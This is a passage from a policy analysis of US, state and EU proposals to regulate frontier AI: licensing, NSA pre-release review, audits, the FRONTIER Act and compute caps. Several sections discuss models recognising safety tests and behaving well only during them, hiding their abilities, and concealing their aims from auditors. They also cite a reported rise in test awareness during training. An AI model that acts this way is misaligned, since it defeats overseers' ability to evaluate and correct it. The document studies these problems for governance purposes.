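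Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, came closer to a licence with the American AI Security Act, which they introduced on 10 November 2026. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the bill would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version.

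The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. Gottheimer thinks that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

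If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but it makes the law's effectiveness depend on the NSA's staffing. For example, using invented figures, if the agency could finish four reviews in 60 days and developers submitted six models, two could be released without a completed review. This would be most likely when several rivals were hurrying to release models at once. Developers might also gain by answering the agency's questions slowly, unless the regulations paused the deadline until they answered.

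Most of the dangers on the NSA's list are things people might do with a model. A test of hacking skill is also relevant to misalignment, since a model that can't break into computers is less dangerous whatever it is pursuing. But the test doesn't show whether a skilled model would try to break in without instructions.

### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

Gottheimer's bill would replace a voluntary arrangement. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a framework that AI developers could choose to join. The NSA's director would use classified tests of cyber skills to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

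Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But the final order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models for all users in response. The executive order's disclaimer didn't prevent the licence requirement, because the disclaimer applied only to its own section of the order and the department relied on export law.

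The episode showed that the government could stop a released model very quickly, at least when the developer cooperated, but it was a poor licensing process. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the legal basis, says the letter was secret and came without warning. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, yet it covered all foreign nationals and did not explain which such uses the models made possible. The essay also questions whether answering a foreigner's question over the internet counts as exporting the model, since the user never sees its weights or code. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision or needed to.

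On 26 June the department let named organisations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter said that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The department later withdrew the licence requirement completely.

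For a few weeks, the United States had something like government approval of frontier models without a licensing law. Companies had no published standard to meet, and officials had no deadline for answering them. A statute could set both, so even a developer that dislikes licensing might prefer a statute to another letter.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has since written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal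 agency that could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

This would protect Anthropic against a repeat of June. It also puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas an applicant for a licence has to prove its case. When the evidence is weak, the side with the burden loses. Baker Botts notes that, judging by the leading developers' incident reports, no AI incident has yet caused damage above $1bn or widespread deaths. A judge would therefore have to stop a model based on a forecast of harm. Tests might support a forecast about biological weapons, but they would provide little evidence against a model that hid its aims.

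The American proposals differ most in what happens when the government does nothing:

| Measure | What the developer must do before release | Who can prevent release | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Obtain a licence | An independent oversight body | The model stays unreleased |
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Take part in testing | Nobody, if the developer complies | The developer can release |
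| Executive order (June 2026) | Nothing compulsory | Nobody, under the order itself | The developer can release |
| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | Submit the model for review | The NSA, through its recommendations | The developer can release after the deadline |
| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | Test the model and publish safety plans and reports | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The developer can release |

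Only the 2023 framework would have kept a model off the market until somebody approved it.

### What would count as proof

People who want AI systems to be licensed before release usually blame the technology for the risk. But if they are right, a licence is hard to grant, because a government agency can't verify a very capable system any better than its developers can.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose an authority thinks that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that safe models always pass its tests. If dangerous models pass only a fifth of the time, then out of every 1,000 models, 900 safe ones and 20 dangerous ones pass, so passing lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. But if dangerous models recognise the test and always behave well during it, all 1,000 pass, and the chance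 stays at 10%.

Suppose the authority will license a model only if the chance of danger is below 5%. A model that passes the good test gets its licence, but no model can qualify using the useless test, so the licensing requirement becomes a ban. If the authority raised its limit to 15%, every model would qualify, and a licence would not distinguish safer models from more dangerous ones.

Real tests probably fall between these extremes, and they work better for some dangers than for others. An evaluator can ask a model for help with a pathogen and have a biologist check the answers, although a model that hid its abilities would make this test unreliable too. A licence could also require protection against theft, risk assessments before training and a register of incidents, as the OpenAI researchers suggested. These conditions would make developers more careful, but they wouldn't reduce the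 residual risk.

MIRI might be happy with a licence that nobody could obtain, because it would amount to the ban MIRI wants, one that a developer could end by producing the proof. But after refusing every application for years, the licensing agency would face enormous pressure to accept less evidence. The FDA has also faced demands for speed. Its median review of drug applications took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, while its median review of standard applications took about ten months in 2018. Guha and colleagues cite research suggesting that the FDA may have saved time partly by relying on weaker evidence.

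### Whether an agency could do the work

Guha and colleagues doubt that licensing is practical even for more ordinary harms. Car crash tests imitate real accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate, so regulators would struggle to write a standard before they knew how people would use the model. This objection is weaker for a narrow law such as the American AI Security Act, because the NSA doesn't need to foresee every use of a model to assess whether it can help make a nerve agent.

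They also question whether language models add much to the risk of biological weapons, because Wikipedia contained pointers similar to those an earlier study had obtained from chatbots. The comparison used chatbots from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

Updates are harder to license because developers change their models often, and a change can make a model more dangerous or easier to misuse. Requiring a new licence for every update would overwhelm the agency with applications and delay fixes, but if no update needed one, the licence would soon be out of date. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, and it has begun to approve some future changes along with the original device. Under Gottheimer's bill, regulators would have to decide which modifications were substantial enough to require another review.

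A licensing agency would need people who can evaluate frontier models, and the government already has trouble hiring and keeping them. Developers abroad could also ignore the rules, and progress in algorithms lets smaller models catch up with larger ones. Guha and colleagues cite a company's claim to have matched OpenAI's GPT-2 XL using only ordinary processors. But GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, so the example shows that old capabilities become easier to reproduce, not that a small company can evade a licence at the frontier. Licensing a few frontier developers could still delay a dangerous capability, though perhaps only until unlicensed developers could reproduce it.

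To reduce these problems, Guha and colleagues suggest first trying "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. The Risk Evaluation Act would similarly give officials experience with frontier models before anyone designed a licence.

### Training and internal use

A licence to release a system does not restrict what the developer does before release. The Risk Evaluation Act defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". A company that starts training a covered model would have to take part in the programme, so the government could ask about the training run, but the bill gives it no power to stop the run. Gottheimer's reviews also come before deployment.

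No rule about releases would have stopped July's Hugging Face breach. A review period could leave a developer's best model available to its own researchers but not to customers for 60 days. If AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei says, failing to cover internal use is a large omission. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could reach development and internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but only if the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

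Requiring a licence to train a model would cover risks that arise before release, but the authority would have to decide with less evidence, before there was a model to test. It could require further approval at set points during training, when it could test the unfinished model. A deceptive model might still pass those tests.

### Who writes the standard

People who blame profit have a different objection, which Ferguson's "moat-digging" remark reflects. They suspect that large companies will shape the licence to keep rivals out. An agency short of experts will rely on advice from the leading developers, whose staff know the most about frontier models, and those developers may recommend tests that suit their own methods. Some of them asked for licensing themselves. Besides Altman, Microsoft called for licences for large models and the data centres that host them.

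A licence can protect large companies even without such influence. If an application cost $20m, it would add 1% to the cost of a $2bn training run but use up half the money of a start-up that had raised $40m.

Guha and colleagues collect evidence from other licensed industries. In a study of 63 new drugs and biological products approved in the United States between 2009 and 2018, the median cost of bringing one to market was $1.141bn. Another study found that new therapeutic devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. Some research on licensed occupations finds that quality improves less and less as requirements become stricter. A 2015 White House report found that occupational licensing reduces employment in the licensed jobs and lowers the pay of unlicensed workers relative to similar workers with licences.

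These findings make the worry credible, but they don't measure how much of it would apply to AI. Developing a drug and testing it properly would be expensive even without the FDA. In AI, a start-up that can't afford an application can't afford a frontier training run either.

Supporters of licensing can argue that a narrow law would do little harm to competition. If only the few most capable models need a licence, most start-ups will never apply for one. The government could also publish its fees and scale them to the applicant's revenue, so that newcomers would pay little. Producing the evidence for an application often costs more than the fee, but an agency that tests models itself, as the NSA would, takes on some of that cost.

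Even when licensing covers only the most capable models, the models it exempts become more capable every year, so a fixed threshold will require more and more developers to get a licence. Raising the threshold with the frontier keeps start-ups exempt, but a model that was dangerous enough to need approval last year may not need it this year.

Companies can also use their influence to weaken a rule. Trump had planned to sign a broader version of his executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Anthropic's draft bill would apply only to the largest developers, including Anthropic, so it doesn't look like an attempt to burden start-ups. But it would make it difficult to stop one of Anthropic's models. Limiting a law to the largest developers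 doesn't guard against this kind of influence, because those companies have the most lobbyists.

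## Mandatory evaluations and outside audits

A licensing agency would rely heavily on evaluations, but a government can also require them without requiring a licence. It can make developers test their models, let outsiders check the work and publish some of the results. Officials then don't have to declare any model safe, but a bad result may have no legal consequences.

Testing and auditing are technical remedies because they address how little anyone knows about what a model will do. But many auditors are businesses with clients, so the profit motive can also make the remedy fail, as critics of profit would expect.

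### What evaluators and auditors check

Some evaluations measure capability. A tester might ask a model to break into a set of computer systems and count how many it gets into. Other evaluations measure inclination, for example by giving the model an ordinary job and a chance to cheat, then seeing whether it does. Developers also test safeguards, such as a model's refusal to help with a weapon, by having people look for ways around them.

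A model's dangerous capabilities matter even when its safeguards are strong. One test might show that a model is highly skilled at hacking, and another that it nearly always refuses to attack anyone. Its developer might reasonably release it to customers, but a thief who stole the model could train the refusals away.

An audit examines the developer. Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that breaks into more than half of the systems in a test. An evaluator measures how many the model breaks into. An auditor checks whether the company ran the test it had promised, recorded the score honestly and gave somebody the authority to stop the release. The auditor might also ask the much harder question of whether half was a sensible limit.

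Evaluations and audits reduce the danger only if somebody acts on the findings. A law can specify in advance what a developer must do after a bad result, require the developer to send that result to an official, and let the official enforce the rule. A law that only requires publication leaves the response to customers, investors and journalists.

### Why a failed test is better evidence than a passed one

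Suppose, as in the licensing example, that one model in ten is dangerous. This time dangerous models fail the test only 20% of the time, while harmless models fail it 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 20 dangerous ones and 9 harmless ones fail. A failure raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 69%. The other 971 models pass, including 80 dangerous ones, so a pass lowers the chance only to 8%.

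A failure is strong evidence of danger here because harmless models rarely fail. If a badly designed test failed 10% of them, 90 harmless models would fail alongside the 20 dangerous ones, and a model that failed would have only an 18% chance of being dangerous. Capability tests produce few such false alarms, since a model that breaks into a well-defended system has demonstrated the ability to do so. Tests of inclination are easier to dispute because the tester often has to invent a strange situation, which the model may treat as fiction.

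A model can also pass because the testers didn't try hard enough. A model may fail at a task until someone gives it better tools, more time or a hint, and customers and criminals will have longer to experiment than any evaluator.

Rare misbehaviour is particularly hard to rule out. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3/n of such cases. After 300 clean tests, it could still misbehave about once in 100 uses. Showing that it misbehaves less than once in a million uses would take about three million clean tests. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

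The assumption that models behave the same way in evaluations as they do in use is getting weaker. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that a model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested more often as training went on, rising from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. The researchers also found that this awareness made the model less likely to act covertly, so it may partly explain a good test result. Models may also recognise tests more often than these figures show, because a model could do so without writing it down.

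Capability tests can give unclear answers even when they are run honestly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026 METR published three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a law required extra safeguards above a certain horizon, a developer could argue for whichever estimate fell below it.

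Testing an AI model can itself create danger. July's Hugging Face breach began during an internal OpenAI evaluation that, according to the company, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Measuring how well a model hacks requires asking it to hack, so a law that requires more of these tests should also require secure places to run them.

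### What the states and the European Union require

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved, though they don't have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

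Under California's approach, developers largely write the standards they have to meet. This makes it harder for a company to promise one thing and do another, but a company that promises little can comply easily. An annual audit would catch more broken promises but wouldn't require companies to promise more.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks to the public. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can act on a bad result by restricting the model or ordering its withdrawal from the European market, although a withdrawal wouldn't stop an American developer from using the model at home.

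### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would create two kinds of outside check. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to determine whether they had followed their own safety framework. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their framework and safeguards were good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, highlights this difference, which means that a developer below the top tier could pass its audit by faithfully following a mediocre framework.

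The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which is better than leaving them entirely to developers. A developer could still change its framework if it published a justification for any significant change within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its promise to pause, unless the department's rules had required such a promise.

For the largest developers, the process would run as follows:

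1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any corrections the verifier recommends.
3. The verifier has seven days to say whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department this opinion and publishes the report with sensitive material removed.

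If a verifier learns that an earlier finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report that too. The checks cover models the developer uses internally, so a verifier could examine the kind of unreleased system behind July's breach.

The government would learn a great deal this way, but the bill does less to make developers follow the verifier's advice. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1m a day. The bill doesn't expressly require it to make the verifier's corrections, although later regulations might. A developer could describe a few token steps and continue as before even if the verifier called them inadequate, with some damage to its reputation.

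The verifier would also apply an unusual standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a catastrophe would do $1,000bn of damage, so a 10% chance of one amounts to $100bn of expected damage. If the model's anticipated benefits were $150bn, its safeguards would be acceptable. A model with a 1% risk and only $5bn of benefits would fail, because its expected damage is $10bn.

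Critics of profit should like that this standard counts damage to everyone, not only what the developer would have to pay. But it would allow a very dangerous model if the expected benefits were large enough, and developers have a strong incentive to promise large benefits. If the technical diagnosis is right, the risk estimates are also mostly guesswork.

#### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest provision would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, before completing a full finding. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. Disobeying an order could cost $10m a day,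 and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The FRONTIER Act sets the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as Anthropic's draft bill. Anthropic's draft would make the government persuade a judge before stopping a model, while the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary order a stop without going to a judge first. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence, but in most cases no court could review the order until it became final. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by renaming a copy.

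The hard part is deciding when a risk is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, similarly objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

The bill's wording may be broader than these critics assume. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a secretary could argue that a dangerous model poses a risk now even if the disaster might be a year away. A cautious secretary, or a court, could read the phrase more narrowly. Under either reading, the risk must be foreseeable and material, which is difficult to show for a model that has passed every test.

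The procedure would also protect developers from improvised orders. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this process. But this rule might not have prevented the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, because the letter cited military-intelligence uses.

#### The November rewrite

The July bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, it would make the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois a federal matter. Illinois could have lost its audit requirement before the first audit took place.

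Trahan published an outline of a new version of the bill on 19 November. It would override only weaker state laws, "to create a federal floor". According to Lau and colleagues' summary of Politico's reporting, it would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Auditors would then examine the work Amodei says is speeding up AI development. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill with Trahan, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan had not released the full text.

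Audits may still be one of the easier parts of an AI law to pass. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena's outlet that large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Developers may like audits partly because an audit, unlike a licence, lets them decide whether to release a model.

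### Voluntary audits and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that dismissed its auditor after a damaging report would be somewhat embarrassed, but the government could not fine it under the accord.

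Anthropic had already gone further on access. In September it committed to the permanent outside evaluators that Amodei had proposed, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch training runs as they happened and see models the company never meant to release, while a yearly auditor might learn about a dangerous experiment ten months after it ended.

An evaluator who works inside a company also depends on it for access, which the company can withdraw. After sharing an office with the staff for a year, the evaluator may also find it awkward to accuse them of recklessness. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right to records, staff and systems, and would require their reports to disclose any important limits on their access. Embedded evaluators would be more useful with the same protections, because a company is most likely to restrict access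 when it has something to hide.

### When a developer chooses and pays its auditor

Better tests can't remove the conflict of interest in auditing. A developer wants a favourable report, and an auditor wants the developer to hire it again, which can bias the audit even without a bribe. Suppose an auditor charges $5m a year and expects to keep a client for ten years. An honest but damaging report in the first year could cost it $45m in later fees, while the people a dangerous model might harm aren't its clients.

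Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy for this problem in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there had to obtain environmental audits from private firms that they chose and paid themselves. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years on an experiment involving 473 plants. About half the plants kept the ordinary system, and the researchers changed several things for the others:

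- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. Duflo and colleagues found that the real figure was 59%. The auditors tended to record emissions just below the legal limit. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

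The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the bonus. But it is strong evidence that who hires an auditor, and on what terms, can greatly affect the result. The auditors in the ordinary system could have found the pollution with the instruments and training they already had.

The FRONTIER Act adopts some of these ideas but not the main one:

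| | Gujarat's reformed audits | FRONTIER Act's annual audit | FRONTIER Act's licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The regulator, at random | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules still to come |
| Who repeats the work | Independent engineers, on a random sample | Nobody routinely | Another assessment, if the Commerce Department orders one |
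| Reward for accuracy | A bonus in the second year | None | The chance to keep its licence |

The rule against paying annual auditors according to their findings is sensible but doesn't remove the problem, because the developer can choose another firm the following year. The auditor gets its $5m whatever it finds, but still stands to lose $45m if it isn't rehired. The bill also forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. That rules out owning shares, but not the hope of being hired again, since the bill expressly lets the developer pay the auditor.

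Licensed verifiers would face more pressure to be honest. They would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, and they could lose their licences if the models they verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had spotted the problem and recommended a suitable correction. Fathom thinks competition between verifiers will improve their methods and the threat of losing a licence will keep them honest.

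Competition improves auditing only if the customer wants accurate audits. Gujarat's auditors were also private firms, and the factories that chose them did not want unfavourable reports. The threat of losing a licence may also be a weak deterrent for verifiers, because the department might discover a lenient report only after something had gone wrong, and serious AI disasters have so far been rare. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Qualified organisations might refuse the work without this protection, but the protection would remove another reason to be thorough.

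The European Commission's power to appoint its own experts comes closer to Gujarat's system, since the company under examination doesn't choose them. But the Commission can appoint experts when it needs to check compliance or investigate a risk, rather than assigning an auditor to every developer. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah lawmakers are considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to handle companies that choose and pay their own auditors. The lawmakers want to avoid expanding the government.

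Copying Gujarat's approach wouldn't require a large agency. The FRONTIER Act already makes large developers pay fees that fund a federal register. Congress could collect verification fees the same way and let the Commerce Department assign a licensed verifier to each developer. A second verifier could repeat some of the first one's tests without knowing the original results.

Random assignment works less well when there are only a few organisations to choose from. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, while only a few companies build frontier models and few outsiders can evaluate them. A new verifier also needs time to understand a developer's systems, so frequent changes could make the checks worse. One solution is to appoint each verifier for a fixed term of several years that the developer can't shorten or extend.

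A larger difference is that smoke has a true concentration, which a second engineer can measure. At the event that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure and what standard companies had to meet. He has an interest in keeping audits predictable for his members, but he is right that those definitions come first. A second verifier can repeat a hacking test and compare the scores, but can't measure whether a model's benefits outweigh a risk that nobody knows how to estimate.

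The Gujarat auditors could find the truth but had financial reasons to hide it. Paying auditors centrally and assigning them at random are good remedies for that, and AI audits will need both for everything an auditor can measure. But if a very capable model conceals its aims, even an honest auditor with no commercial ties to the developer may approve it.

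## Compute limits, construction moratoria and bans on superintelligence

Audits and licences both require somebody to judge whether a model is safe, which may be impossible if the model hides its aims. A limit on computing power avoids this problem if it prevents anyone from training a superintelligent system, because officials then never have to judge one.

In the earlier safety-spending example, a more careful developer could not reduce the residual risk f. A compute limit could, because it rules out the largest projects, where f is probably highest. It would also rule out large projects that would have been harmless.

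### Why compute is a point of control

Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Officials can count chips and operations, and large data centres are hard to hide. A supplier can refuse to sell chips, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on. Very few companies make the hardware. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest circuits.

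An H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁵ operations, about half of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, would take 10,000 of these chips 29 days. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $300m.

Governments can regulate AI through compute in three ways. The mildest is to set a threshold that triggers other duties. For example, the testing programme in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by Congress Docket. Developers could still train models with as much compute as they liked. A cap would make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. A capacity limit would restrict the total supply of chips or data centres, whatever people used them for.

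A badly set compute threshold does more harm as a cap than as a trigger for testing. If a trigger is too low, some harmless models go through unnecessary tests. A cap stops anyone from building those models if it is too low, and permits dangerous ones if it is too high.

### How a fixed cap erodes

A compute cap limits the number of operations used in training, but the danger depends on what the finished model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a fixed cap allows r^t times as much effective training after t years. If r is three and the cap is 10²⁵ operations, then after two years a developer could legally train a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations when the law passed.

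Nobody knows r precisely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from models built between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval ran from five to 14 months. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. These estimates have very different consequences for a cap:

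| Estimate | Fall in compute needed each year | Effective training admitted after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3 times |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 8 times |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 16 times |
| Halving every five months | 5.3-fold | 28 times |

How quickly better algorithms erode a compute cap may also depend on model size. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the past improvement came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, and small models had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If that pattern continues, a low cap should erode more slowly than a high one.

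A regulator can lower the cap every year to compensate. At r = 3, a cap of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. But if r were 5.3, the lower cap would still allow about three times as much effective training as the original did. Lower caps also affect more people, because chips keep getting faster and a training run that once needed a huge data centre eventually fits in a modest one.

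A training cap also does not limit the compute a developer uses after training. Giving a finished model more time to reason through a problem can improve its answers.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's researchers have drafted a treaty that would combine a cap with control of the chips themselves. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these rules for training a new model:

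| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Allowed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if the developer declares the run and accepts monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The treaty would also forbid anyone from using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. People could keep using today's models, but nobody could train a new one with even a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

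The countries don't trust one another, so much of the draft deals with verification:

1. Each country finds its AI chips and moves any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility.
2. Monitors check what the chips in those facilities are doing.
3. Monitors also follow new chips from the factory, so that they can't disappear into a secret data centre.
4. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites help to find anything a country has hidden.

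The limit is as low as 16 chips because even a cluster that small could carry out a run that the treaty monitors. Sixteen H100s would reach 10²² operations in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who hid a few such clusters could therefore break the rules on declaring a run but would struggle to train a forbidden model.

To keep its caps effective for longer, the treaty would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. This may be its most intrusive part, because governments would have to police what scientists study. It would also be hard to enforce, since a few people with a good idea are much harder to detect than 10,000 chips. MIRI's researchers think the treaty would work if countries adopted it now, but they accept that advances in AI could weaken it and that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

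### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The best-known U.S. proposal to limit total capacity is Senate bill S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March. In a release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez described it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity", and Ocasio-Cortez said that "we must choose humanity over profit".

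The bill's opening findings mix the two diagnoses in the same way. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, but most of the warnings around it are about jobs. They also list the fortunes of five billionaires.

Once the bill became law, nobody could start, continue or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws that met every condition below:

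| What the later laws must ensure | Diagnosis it fits best |
|---|---|
| The government approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or humanity's future | Technical |
| Policies prevent AI from displacing workers | Profit |
| AI companies share their wealth with Americans | Profit |
| New data centres don't raise consumers' electricity or utility bills | Profit |
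| New data centres don't worsen climate change or harm the environment | Profit |
| Affected communities can approve or reject a data centre | Profit |
| Data centres receive no government subsidies | Profit |
| Data centres create union jobs with strong labour standards | Profit |

One of the new laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

Only one of the eight conditions is mainly about whether AI is safe. If Congress created an excellent licensing system but did nothing about union jobs, the moratorium would continue. A law could also meet the safety condition without covering internal use, which is the gap that July's Hugging Face breach exposed.

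The conditions also can't bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. They are better understood as the sponsors' demands in a future negotiation.

The reporting rules also suggest that the bill was written with other harms in mind. Every quarter, the energy secretary would have to report on each data centre's water use, energy use, emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, wages and more. The list doesn't include the number of chips or the size of training runs, so the reports would do little to help an official find out whether somebody was training a dangerous model.

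Far more voters worry about electricity bills than about superintelligence, so a bill that combines these demands might attract enough support to slow AI when a narrower one could not. But Congress can satisfy those voters with milder measures. According to Crowell & Moring, the No Harm Data Centers Act would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure. On 9 November the Senate also voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from costs linked to data centres. If bills stop rising, many supporters of a moratorium may lose interest, even though the training runs will continue.

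### Whether halting construction limits dangerous training

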